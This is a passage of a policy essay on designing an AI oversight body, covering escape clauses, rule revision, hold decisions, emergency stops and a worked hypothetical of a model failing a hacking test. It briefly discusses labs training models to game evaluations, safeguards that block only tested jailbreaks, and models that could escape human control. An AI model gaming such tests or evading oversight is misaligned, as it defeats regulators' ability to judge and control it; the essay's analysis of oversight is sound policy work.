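A statute could keep the principles stage from lasting indefinitely by specifying in advance when a principle should become a rule. For example, it could require the overseer to adopt a fixed trigger once two teams, assessing the same models separately, agree in 19 cases out of 20 on whether a model crosses it. Labs would then have less to gain from calling the science immature, because the overseer could run the comparison and publish the result.

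## Allowing exceptions, revising rules and spotting failure

Even a rule that testers can apply without argument will sometimes lead to a bad decision. Suppose a model completes thirteen hacking tasks and goes on hold, and a week later criminals start shutting down hospitals through a software flaw that the model could repair in hours. Almost anyone would want the hospitals to have the model. But if the overseer can lift a hold whenever that seems sensible, the lab has a reason to negotiate over every hold. An *escape clause* lets officials set a rule aside under stated conditions but penalizes them for doing so.

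### A price for breaking the rule

In *Monetary Policy Strategies*, Flood and Isard (1989) worked out the idea for central banks. They doubted that anyone could write rules in advance for wars or market panics, but they also worried about time inconsistency. In their scheme, the bank follows a simple rule in normal times and incurs a fixed penalty, such as smaller bonuses or "endless Congressional testimony", whenever it departs from the rule. If the penalty is the right size, the bank departs from the rule only when a shock is large.

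The same reasoning works for a hold. Suppose the head of the oversight body gains 3 from lifting a hold under ordinary pressure, counting the lab's gratitude and less friction with the minister, and 10 from lifting it in a true emergency. If the penalty for an override is 5, the head will refuse ordinary requests and act in the emergency. If the gain from yielding to pressure rises to 6, the clause fails, because the head now benefits from lifting the hold in both cases. Raising the penalty to 8 would fix that. But once yielding to pressure is worth more than 10, any penalty large enough to prevent it also blocks the emergency exception, so somebody else has to judge whether there is an emergency.

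A good escape clause also improves what happens when the bank uses it. Let *q* be the share of periods in which the bank follows a zero-inflation rule, *k* its temptation to inflate and *a* the weight society puts on stable prices. In Flood and Isard's model, inflation in the other periods averages

*k* / (*a* + *q*),

compared with *k*/*a* under full discretion. With *a* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, that is 0.56*k* instead of *k*, because people who expect the rule to hold most of the time agree to lower wages. If shocks are evenly spread between −*U* and *U*, the best *q* solves *q*² + *q* = 2*k*/*U*. The bank should follow the rule half the time when *k* is three eighths of *U*, and always once *k* equals *U*. Athey and colleagues found a similar cut-off for discretion.

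Flood and Isard wanted central bankers who share society's preferences, unlike Rogoff's conservative banker, who would be too slow to override the rule. They also wanted a precisely defined rule, since officials can't face a penalty for breaking a vague one. Officials would presumably face a smaller penalty for overriding a rule that people trust less, although Flood and Isard write the opposite.

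Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, combined the two approaches. A politician appoints a conservative central banker and can still dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The penalty protects the banker in ordinary times. After an extreme shock, the banker knows that the politician would accept the penalty, and gives way before being dismissed. A minister who would incur a penalty for overriding an AI overseer could likewise change its decisions without ever using that power, so a record of no overrides doesn't prove that the overseer was independent.

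Expectations can also defeat an escape clause, even when the penalty for using it is set correctly. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) showed this for currency pegs. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which raises unemployment at the old exchange rate and makes the devaluation more tempting. The result can be much worse than under a peg that nobody can change. Obstfeld thought Italy had probably suffered this way, with high unemployment even in periods when it didn't devalue.

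Labs could do the same to an overseer. If they expect it to refuse exceptions, they wait for a model to pass before promising it to customers, and pressure stays at 3. If they expect it to agree, they sign the contracts first, and pressure rises to 6 because a refusal would hurt thousands of businesses. Either expectation comes true if the override cost is 5, but at 7 the overseer refuses even under the higher pressure, so only the expectation of refusal comes true.

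### Making an override costly

Britain relies on publicity when inflation misses its 2 percent target. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter to the chancellor, the finance minister. According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters*, the letter must explain why inflation missed the target, how the Bank is responding and how long the return to target should take. If inflation is still more than one point off target after three months, the governor has to write again.

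In his letter of 30 April 2026, Andrew Bailey blamed the conflict in the Middle East for much of the rise in inflation to 3.3 percent and reported that the Bank had left its interest rate at 3.75 percent (Bailey, 2026). He had also written in June, September and December 2025, so writing again was probably no longer embarrassing. On the scale used above, the harm to a governor from a fourth letter in eleven months might be 1. The letters still do some good, because they contain forecasts that critics can check later.

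The June 2025 exchange followed an error by the statistics office, which had overstated April's inflation by 0.1 percentage points, according to HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2025). The corrected figure of 3.4 percent still required a letter, but a reported 3.1 percent corrected to 3.0 would not have. An AI rule should therefore specify what happens to a hold if a recount lowers the score from ten to nine.

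The British government also has a reserve power over interest rates. Section 19 of the Bank of England Act, in *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), lets the Treasury direct the Bank, after consulting the governor, if the Treasury is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The Treasury's order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. No government used the power in its first 25 years.

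That is a good model for a reversible decision, but it has two gaps that matter more for AI. The first is that Parliament votes after the order takes effect, and long recesses don't count towards the 28 days, so an order made just before a six-week recess could run for ten weeks without a vote. Even one day would be too long if the order allowed the release of an open-weight model, because the release couldn't be undone. The second is that the section doesn't forbid a new order after the first expires. The American president's repeated renewals of the TikTok reprieve show that an expiry date can mean little without a limit on renewals.

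Requiring a supermajority, which means more votes than a simple majority, makes an exception harder to get without punishing anyone. Suppose each member of a seven-person board would grant an ordinary request with a probability of 40 percent and an emergency request with a probability of 90 percent:

| Votes needed | Ordinary requests granted | Emergency requests granted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 29% | 99.7% |
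| 5 of 7 | 10% | 97% |
| 6 of 7 | 2% | 85% |

Five votes looks like a good compromise. But the table assumes that members decide independently, and a minister who can frighten one of them can probably frighten all seven. Requiring a second body's consent helps only if that body doesn't depend on the same minister. An escape clause for the ten-task rule might read:

1. The board may release a held model to named users for up to fourteen days if five members find that this is needed to stop serious harm already under way.
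2. A judge must agree.
3. Before the release, the overseer publishes its reasons and each member's vote.
4. The board can renew the exception once, with six votes.
5. The board can't use this clause to release a model's weights.

Officials should bear most of the cost of an exception. Obstfeld's example was a salary cut, with the money going back into the government's budget. An official under pressure has much less reason to refuse an exception if the public pays most of the cost.

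### Changing the rule for everyone

Unlike an exception, which affects one case, a revision affects every later one. Officials who want to avoid the drawbacks of an exception may try to present it as a revision, for example by raising the threshold for a hold from ten completed tasks to fourteen while a model that completed thirteen is on hold. A simple safeguard is to apply each new version of the rules only to models that labs submit after its publication.

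The EU has had trouble keeping its compute threshold up to date. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ operations when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this by *delegated act*, a measure it writes itself that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission still hadn't committed to one by April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the threshold.

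Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the few leading models should rise as training runs grow, but one meant to mark a fixed level of danger should fall as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for the same ability halved each year, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would need only 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026. An overseer should state its threshold's purpose before anyone asks it to change the threshold.

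The EU changed other parts of the Act much faster, although that took a full legislative vote. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, which include those used for hiring and credit checks. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties were due to start, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still started on time, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

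Lawmakers had a respectable reason for the delay, because the technical standards companies needed were late, and so were the national authorities that would check compliance. But companies that had prepared on time got little for it, and others now have some reason to doubt the 2027 date. Anthropic's change to its pause commitment raised a similar doubt. The amendment took eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025, while the supposedly quicker procedure for the compute threshold had produced nothing by April. The speed of a change seems to have depended more on how much governments wanted it than on how hard it was to make.

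Scheduled reviews make the timing of a revision less suspicious. The AI Act already requires regular reviews of its list of banned practices, and the omnibus expanded that list to include systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. An old rule should stay in force until a new one replaces it, because if it lapsed when a review went unfinished, a lab that disliked it would only have to cause delay. An exception, however, should expire by itself. A hacking test that becomes outdated every four months needs three reviews a year, and each review gives lobbyists a chance to weaken the test.

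### Tightening quickly and loosening slowly

A one-way design lets experts tighten a rule immediately but loosen it only through a slow public procedure. If testers discover that models completing eight tasks can do serious damage, the experts can lower the rule's trigger from ten tasks to eight the same day. Raising it would take a published proposal, ninety days of comments and a vote. This design suits an overseer that is mostly pressured to be lenient, especially if it can't reverse a mistaken release.

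The EU omnibus partly restricts exceptions by rule. The Commission may limit some duties for AI in regulated products only if other product laws protect people at least as well and the change doesn't reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But someone still has to judge what counts as the overall level.

One objection is that rules can become too strict even when nobody is biased. Suppose the right trigger is ten tasks and each quarter the experts' honest estimate is nine, ten or eleven, with equal probability. If they can lower the trigger at once but can't raise it within the year, there is an 80 percent chance that it will be nine by the end of the year. Labs might also stop volunteering awkward results if new evidence can only make the rules stricter. Both problems shrink if each quick tightening expires after ninety days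 unless the slow procedure confirms it.

Officials can also abuse a power to tighten rules quickly. Washington's June 2026 order against Anthropic, for example, applied to one company and came without published evidence. An overseer can reduce this danger by applying any quick change to every model with the same score and by filing the evidence that day. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) studies governments that use AI to make administrative decisions, and argues that a later, hostile government can learn exactly what it can get past review from the clear criteria an earlier one wrote to restrain officials. The same could happen to an AI overseer, so designers should ask how a successor they distrust would use each power.

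### What failure looks like from outside

Some signs of failure can show up in an overseer's records before there is an accident, but each has an innocent explanation too:

| Sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board overrules its testers in one direction | Pressure | Testers are too cautious | Dated advice, the decision and any new evidence |
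| Holds end just before launches | The lab's schedule drives decisions | Staff work faster to meet a date | The launch date given at the start, and later changes |
| Heads leave early | Ministers push them out | Better pay elsewhere, or illness | Term served, disputes, next job |
| Scores bunch just under the trigger | Labs train models to the test | Labs added safeguards, as intended | Every run, and results on fresh tasks |
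| Exceptions repeat | Officials give way | The rule is badly written | Who asked, on what grounds, who agreed |
| The trigger never fires | It is too high, or testers avoid it | Labs stay well below it | All scores, near misses and drills |

If a board overrules its testers eight times and shortens the hold every time, luck is an unlikely explanation. A run that one-sided would happen less than 1 percent of the time if shortening and lengthening were equally likely each time. Seven out of eight would be much weaker evidence, since a split at least that lopsided happens by chance about 7 percent of the time. Even eight out of eight would not show whether the board was yielding to pressure or correcting overcautious testers, who may expect more blame for a dangerous release than for a needless hold. A second team that reviews the same files without knowing either answer could help to show which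 explanation is right.

Decisions that follow launch dates are harder to interpret, because the date may have influenced the decision or the lab may have set its launch for the day it expected the hold to end. The overseer should therefore ask for the planned date when the lab submits the model, before anyone knows the score. Even without improper influence, reviewers who hurry to meet a date may do harm, as in the dispute over drug approvals.

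Cukierman and colleagues measured early departures at central banks by dividing the number of changes of governor by the number of years. A rate above 0.25 means that governors last less than four years on average, which is shorter than many governments' terms. An AI overseer founded two years ago has too little history for this measure, but it can record how much of each legal term its heads complete. An early exit is more informative when heads are strongly protected against removal. A long stay can mislead, since a head who always gives way to pressure may keep the job for years.

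When scores bunch just below a trigger, the overseer can test the models on new tasks of the same difficulty. Suppose the trigger is ten tasks, and nine models complete between nine and ten on average, while only one completes between ten and eleven. If the nine do about as well on the new tasks as on the old ones, the rule has probably worked. If they average thirteen, the labs have trained them to the old test, or the old tasks have leaked.

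An oversight body should sort the exceptions it grants by lab and by reason. If four labs all get exceptions because the same task keeps crashing, the rule is flawed, but if one lab gets four exceptions for unrelated reasons, that lab probably has influence over the body.

When a trigger never fires, it takes time to learn whether it works. A test that normally flags 13.5 percent of models has about an 11 percent chance of flagging none of the fifteen that labs release in a year. The overseer can find out sooner by running a drill, in which it gives testers an unlabelled model known to complete fifteen tasks and checks whether a hold letter goes out the next working day.

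### Named owners and two clocks

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a way to keep many of these records. They want anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to say publicly who can stop it, which outsider checks that decision, and what happens when AI develops faster than people can check it. A good answer includes a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and either a stop that somebody has used or tested or an admission that nobody has. They cite the Swiss bank supervisor FINMA, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

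Each important decision would have a named owner. Before anyone acted on it, a record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the decision could still be reversed. The outcome would be added later. The public would see a summary naming the owner and anyone who overrode a warning. The supervisor would keep the evidence and the objectors' names confidential so that junior staff could object safely. It would also record its own decisions not to act, so that forbearance would be visible.

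The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already has a similar provision for responsibility inside labs. Companies must assign responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person, not just a job title, so that an outsider can later ask that person why they approved a release.

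Naming the people who own decisions could make them too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging owners by whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, even if the outcome was bad. That seems right, though it rewards people who are good at paperwork. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. Their fifty historical examples illustrate the idea but don't show that it would work for AI.

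They also want every lab to publish two durations for each new generation of models. The build time runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The check time is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents the team fixed in advance. Comparing the two can show whether checking is falling behind development, though neither measures safety, since a long review can still be a bad one.

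Suppose a lab finishes a model every 60 days and the only review team needs 75 days for each. The second model waits 15 days for its review to begin, the third waits 30, and the fifth waits 60. When the fifth review begins, the sixth model is ready, and the lab may have built it without knowing what was wrong with the fifth. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such unresolved findings *review debt*. They want each lab to state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next major step.

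They accept that "rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it," in this case to whoever decides when training began and when a review is complete. A lab could shorten its published check time by asking the reviewers easier questions. The supervisor would therefore keep both clocks and the raw logs, and publish every change to how it counts.

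## Assigning each oversight decision to a rule or to judgement

An overseer can use fixed rules for some decisions and expert judgement for others. For example, it can commit to a rule for when labs must report an incident and still leave its experts free to interpret a test. Five questions help a designer choose between the two for each decision.

### Five questions

1. How strong is the pressure, and from which side? A list of who gains from leniency or harshness gives a first answer, and records of how often the board overrules its testers give a better one later.
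2. Does the promise lose its appeal once labs have acted? It does if a well-informed stranger with no stake in the outcome would also want to break it on the day.
3. Can an outsider verify the trigger? Two people who read the same test log separately should agree on whether the rule applies.
4. How much do the experts know that a rule would miss? Comparing a panel that has the full file with one that has only the published facts gives an estimate.
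5. Can anyone undo a mistake in time?

Strong pressure and a promise that weakens over time are both reasons for a rule, but only if an outsider can verify the condition that triggers it. Otherwise whoever measures that condition has the discretion, and the lab will lobby them instead. The need for expert knowledge is a reason for judgement. If a mistake would be permanent, the model should stay on hold until someone decides. Reversibility affects only what happens in the meantime, not the choice between a rule and judgement.

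Choosing between a rule and judgement is hardest when pressure is strong, experts know a lot and outsiders can verify little. A rule would then ignore most of the evidence, and a board free to use its judgement would be exposed to the pressure. The overseer can still fix the procedure in advance, including who decides, by what date, and what happens if they don't. Outsiders can check whether that procedure was followed even if they can't judge the model.

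Publishing an unsafe model would be a permanent error, but experts may be the only people who can tell whether a model is safe. A reasonable compromise is to let them withhold a model on their own judgement but require someone else's agreement to release it.

### Ten decisions

| Decision | Pressure | Promise weakens later? | Outsider can verify? | What experts add | Mistake reversible in time? | Assignment |
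|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Moderate, for leniency | A little | Yes | Little | Usually | Rule |
| Access | Strong, from the lab | Yes | Yes | What to ask for | Before release | Rule for the lab, judgement for testers |
| Notification | Weak | No | Mostly | Little | Often not | Rule |
| Timing of tests | Strong near a launch | Yes | Yes | Some | Before release | Rule with one extension (contested) |
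| Choice and reading of tests | Moderate, from lab engineers | No | Poorly | A great deal | By retesting | Judgement, on the record |
| Imposing a hold | Strong, from both sides | Yes | The score, yes | Some | Yes | Rule (contested) |
| Lifting a hold | Strongest, from both sides | Yes | In part | A great deal | Not for open weights | Judgement above a floor, with a costly override (contested) |
| Emergency response | Strong, from both sides | Rarely | Hardly, at first | A lot, but late | The stop, yes; the harm, often not | Prepared short stop, then judgement (contested) |
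| Military or allied exemptions | Very strong, from government | Yes | Barely | Some | Often not | Closed list, with an outside judge (contested) |
| Revising the rules | Rises after a failed test | Yes | The procedure, yes | A great deal | Not always, after loosening | Judgement inside a fixed procedure |

**Coverage.** A rule works well for deciding who is covered, because accounts and chip records can settle the question. The harder choice is what the rule should measure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer also earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. The spending test would include a well-funded start-up with no products yet. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to basing coverage on models at all. Labs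 update their models almost weekly, and many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run. Ball and the Carnegie Endowment paper would both cover the company and everything it builds, which seems the better rule, provided it counts subsidiaries.

**Access.** A rule can require labs to provide access while leaving the overseer to decide which versions of a model to test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that its testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, and that labs often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A statute could require labs to provide any version the testers request within five days. Without that duty, a lab can bargain over access in the week before launch, when the overseer would rather have partial access than none.

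**Notification** is the easiest case for a rule, but the rule should place duties on both labs and officials. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had apparently surprised the government in June, whereas a source close to the company said it had told officials about the launch several times. If officials had to acknowledge each notice in writing and list their objections by a set date, there would be a record to settle the matter.

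**Timing of tests.** OpenAI's June blueprint would make testing before release compulsory but let a lab launch if the testers miss their deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the testing centre's capacity would then limit how many models must be tested before release. If five labs each release three models a year and the centre spends thirty days on each, one at a time, it can test twelve, and the labs can launch the other three untested. More money would help, and the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Bullock reviews, would authorise $100 million a year for the centre, seven to ten times the estimates of its current budget.

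People disagree about whether a lab should be allowed to launch a model when the overseer's test is late. Letting the lab launch rewards it for submitting models when testers are busiest, while making it wait lets the overseer block a model by doing nothing. Extending the deadline once, then letting the lab release the model to a limited group of users whose activity it logs, would split the burden. Open-weight models should still wait for the test result.

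Experts should choose and interpret the tests. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues for licensing private verifiers because the necessary tests don't exist yet. Someone has to invent them, which a rule can't do. Experts also have to spot measures that labs can game by randomly mixing systems. According to Singh and colleagues, these include requirements on a system's accuracy for its worst-served group, although such requirements look fair. Testers should file their interpretation before they hear the lab's.

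**Imposing a hold.** A failing score should trigger the hold automatically, because that is when the overseer is most tempted to abandon its threat. This is contested because most of the models a test flags may be safe. The Washington Examiner piece describes another approach, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model if a private verifier finds it too dangerous. Judges are harder to pressure than a board, but the lab might launch the model before the hearing, so an automatic hold could last until the court decides.

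**Military and allied exemptions.** The government requests these exemptions and usually grants them too, and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking its reasons. A ministry that controls exemptions could also reward labs that accept its terms and keep the others waiting. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates this danger. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), the company argued that officials had labelled it a supply-chain risk because it refused to relax limits on some military uses. In March a judge temporarily blocked parts of that designation, and the government appealed.

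A statute could therefore name the agencies and allied institutes that may keep using a held model, still require the usual tests, and have a judge with security clearance approve each use. Military officials would object that a judge can't assess an urgent operation. This objection is reasonable over a period of hours but much weaker over months.

**Revising the rules.** Khan observes that a body that updates its own standards can always be influenced by the most technically capable party that appears before it, usually a lab. American administrative law already requires notice, public comment and reasons when an agency changes a binding rule. Mehta would add a review at least once a year and a faster route for new kinds of risk. Experts can use their judgement about what to change, as long as they follow that procedure.

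### Lifting a hold

The end of a safety hold shouldn't depend on who represents the lab, which has more reason to lobby as its losses grow each day. When the US government stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing, and its latest valuation exceeded $900 billion. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026), Anthropic executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, met the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background, which reportedly reduced friction.

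Officials had told the company that the restrictions would end once it addressed their security concerns, but this standard included no way to measure whether it had done so. On 26 June they let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later they lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

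An outsider could have checked one part of this settlement, the new filter meant to block the reported technique. Anthropic also promised to give the government advance copies of threat reports, computing power for its research, and staff to work alongside its evaluators. Some of this built on earlier cooperation, and the public record doesn't show what officials demanded. But computing power for government research has no bearing on whether Fable was safe on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* said the conditions looked like what Anthropic had to give to get back online.

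An overseer can prevent such bargaining by stating in the hold letter what it found and what would end the hold. It could then add a condition only if it published new evidence. This protects a lab from a hostile government and makes it harder for a friendly one to lift the hold early.

The condition itself is difficult to write. "Nobody can get past the safeguards" would keep every model on hold, because Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance. The company proposes to score each jailbreak on four points:

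- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone could find it.

In June the two sides disagreed mainly about the first two. Testers could have settled much of this disagreement by running the same requests on other models. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so an overseer should have its own experts assign the scores.

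A lab could also pass a retest by luck. Suppose a model would average eleven completed tasks over many runs, and the hold ends if it averages below ten in a retest of five runs. The model has about a 13 percent chance of passing one retest, but a slightly better than even chance of passing at least one of five. A persistent lab could therefore get a dangerous model released without changing it. If the overseer averages all 25 runs from the five retests, the chance falls to about 1 percent. The overseer should start a new count only when the lab has made a real change to the model or its safeguards.

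A model can pass a fair retest and still have a problem that an expert would notice, such as a filter that blocks only the tested attacks. This is a reason to let experts decide when to lift a hold. But experts face pressure from labs and governments, which is a reason to set a minimum length for the hold, with an override for faulty tests that is deliberately hard to use. Labs can fairly object that a minimum keeps some harmless models off the market.

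Restoring access in stages makes the judgement easier. The overseer can start with vetted security teams, as officials did with Mythos 5, then add customers whose usage is logged by the lab, and then everyone else. If something goes wrong, it can go back a stage. If the model runs on the lab's servers, the hold should also lapse on a set date unless the board publishes new evidence for extending it, so that a government can't prolong it out of spite. A hold on open weights should instead continue until the board publishes evidence for lifting it, because their release can't be reversed.

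### Emergencies

In an emergency, an overseer needs a stop procedure prepared in advance, because a board can't meet in ten minutes. It also needs room for judgement, because an official faced with something nobody foresaw shouldn't have to search for a matching rule. An overseer can use both by stopping the model first and then deciding what to do next.

An automatic stop makes sense when the expected harm from leaving a model running exceeds the harm from shutting it down. Suppose leaving it running during an attack does ten times as much harm per day as shutting it down. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance that a reported attack is real exceeds 10 percent, and the stop should end once investigators put the chance below that. If hospitals depend on the model, leaving it on might do only twice as much harm as shutting it down, and the threshold rises to 50 percent. Officials can work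 out these ratios for stolen weights or an attack on a power grid long before either happens.

Mehta would have standing groups of specialists write these plans in advance. The plans would cover steps such as cutting a model off from the network or revoking access. Mehta also wants controls tightened as soon as test results are dangerous, without waiting for slower indicators. Each plan should list who keeps access. The June order had no such provision, and Nextgov reports that it affected the National Security Agency, which was using the latest Mythos. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, complained that the controls restricted only organisations that needed to test their own systems.

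For events that no plan covers, a duty officer could have the power to stop any model for 72 hours. The officer would send the lab written evidence within a day, and only the board could extend the stop. In June, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and the controls lasted 18 days. Under this rule, officials might well have won an extension, since they thought the danger was serious. But they also told FOX Business that the company hadn't taken their requests seriously enough, which an outsider can't verify when requests are made by phone.

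The officer should also have to treat models that behave the same way equally. If Anthropic's tests were right, the officer would have had to respond to the single working exploit in the June report by stopping several weaker models too, or no model at all. Assigning the decision this way remains contested because a 72-hour stop is long enough to spoil a launch and may be too short to investigate a new kind of failure.

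### One model under three regimes

The hypothetical model that completed thirteen of twenty hacking tasks shows how these choices work together. It fails the test on day 0, a week before launch, and will run only on the lab's servers. The lab can add a filter by day 20 and pass a retest by day 30.

If the alarm is false, four of the tasks were broken, and the hold should end by day 10, when a second team can confirm this. If the danger is real, the tasks were sound, and the transcripts show that an attacker could split a break-in into innocent-looking steps, which neither the filter nor the retest would catch. The lab will fix this on day 80 whether or not it has released the model, so the hold should last until then.

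Three overseers face both cases:

- The strict rule ends the hold when a retest with new safeguards averages below ten, with no exception for broken tasks.
- The free board has seven members and can lift the hold by simple majority at any time.
- The third overseer has a 60-day floor. Lifting the hold sooner takes five votes, published by name, and the second team's finding that the test was faulty. After day 60 the hold lapses unless a majority extends it on new, published evidence.

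Suppose whoever applies the pressure can sway four of the seven members.

| Case | Strict rule | Free board | Floor with override |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm, no pressure | Ends day 30; 20 needless days | Ends day 10 | Ends day 15; 5 needless days |
| False alarm, lab presses for release | Ends day 30; 20 needless days | Ends day 5 | Ends day 15; 5 needless days |
| False alarm, government punishes the lab | Ends day 30; 20 needless days | Still on hold at day 90; 80 needless days | Ends day 60; 50 needless days |
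| Real danger, no pressure | Ends day 30; 50 dangerous days | Ends day 80 | Ends day 80 |
| Real danger, lab presses for release | Ends day 30; 50 dangerous days | Ends day 40; 40 dangerous days | Ends day 60; 20 dangerous days |
| Real danger, government favours the lab | Ends day 30; 50 dangerous days | Ends day 7; 73 dangerous days | Ends day 60; 20 dangerous days |

When the lab presses for release in the false alarm, the free board does best, although it believes the engineers before anyone has checked their claim. When the government wants to punish the lab, the strict rule does best because nobody can influence it. The minister's four votes keep the free board asking for more tests until day 90. Under the third regime, those votes can block the override but can't extend the hold past day 60 without new evidence.

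In the case where the danger is real, the strict rule releases the model on day 30 because the model passes the retest. The lab needs ten more days to persuade the free board, while the minister needs only a week. The floor prevents both early releases, but the four members then let the hold lapse on day 60, although the transcripts would have justified an extension.

Pressure can also lead to the right decision by accident. A government that wanted to punish the lab would keep the free board's hold on the dangerous model in place until day 90, only ten days longer than needed. A government that favoured the lab would end the false alarm immediately.

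If 30 percent of flagged models are dangerous, as in the earlier example of test errors, and every wrong day counts equally, the four pressured runs average 29 wrong days under the strict rule, 45 under the free board and 25 under the floor. If a dangerous day is ten times as bad as a needless one, the weighted averages are 164, 198 and 79. With equal weights, the free board is the best of the three only if fewer than about 15 percent of cases come under this kind of pressure.

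These results depend on the assumptions. If the filter had removed the whole danger, the strict rule would have handled the second case well. If the minister could sway five members and the second team, the override would allow the dangerous model's release on day 15. And if the lab planned to publish the weights, letting the hold lapse on day 60 would make the exposure permanent.

### The case for full discretion

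Advocates of discretion can point to the rows without pressure, where the free board makes no mistakes and the strict rule makes the same two every time. They would say that designers should remove the pressure rather than restrict the experts, because any floor reflects what legislators knew before anyone had seen the model. They could start with broad principles in the statute, as *From Principles to Rules* recommends, and leave all the numbers to experts, who can change them quickly.

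This is the right approach for choosing tests and interpreting their results. For holds, it is right only if pressure stays below that 15 percent, and American law now makes it hard to protect the board members who would need to resist that pressure. A country that can protect them has a good reason to lower its floor.

### The case for a hard stop

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and insists that "you need to stop the car". He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to about 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading the details.

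Advocates of halting development can use the five questions to support their case. If a future model could escape human control, the mistake could be permanent, and no retest would be good enough evidence that the model was safe. Pressure to release models would also grow as they became more useful, and any procedure for lifting a hold would give those applying the pressure another chance to succeed. An outsider can verify a limit on training compute more easily than a claim that a model is safe. Some would therefore ban the development of superintelligence by international agreement until someone can show how to develop it safely.

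That argument is strong if the chance of such a loss is more than tiny. But elected politicians, not an overseer, should decide whether to stop a whole technology. Amodei argues that a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't verify what a company believes, so they can't tell when that promise applies. A legislature could fix this by stating now which findings would start a general stop and preparing the compute limit that would enforce it.

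### The case against any power to block

Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and would also be unwise for political reasons. Under Ball's alternative, labs could opt into oversight by competing private bodies that the government authorises. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. The White House accord of September relies even more on the labs, and Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

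The June order is the best evidence for this position. Officials stopped a model that hundreds of millions of people could use and cut off some of the people defending computer networks. Nextgov adds that Chinese open-source models were beginning to show similar cyber abilities, so a block might not keep the danger away. A power to block can also be used to punish, and the free board's 80 needless days show how that could happen.

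However, Ball's incentive, protection from lawsuits over customer misuse, gives a lab little extra reason to prevent harm from models that only its own staff use. A lab that expects few such lawsuits can also decline to join.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a power to block or reverse model releases. The power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up those dangers. It would include protections against political favouritism. Two such protections would be fixed conditions for lifting a block and equal treatment of similar models.

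Even if the overseer had no power to block models, the government could still block them by other means, as it did in June. Bullock takes no side on whether the June order was wise, but criticises it for relying on legally doubtful powers and giving the company no due process. An overseer with a narrow power to block would at least have to say which test the model failed.
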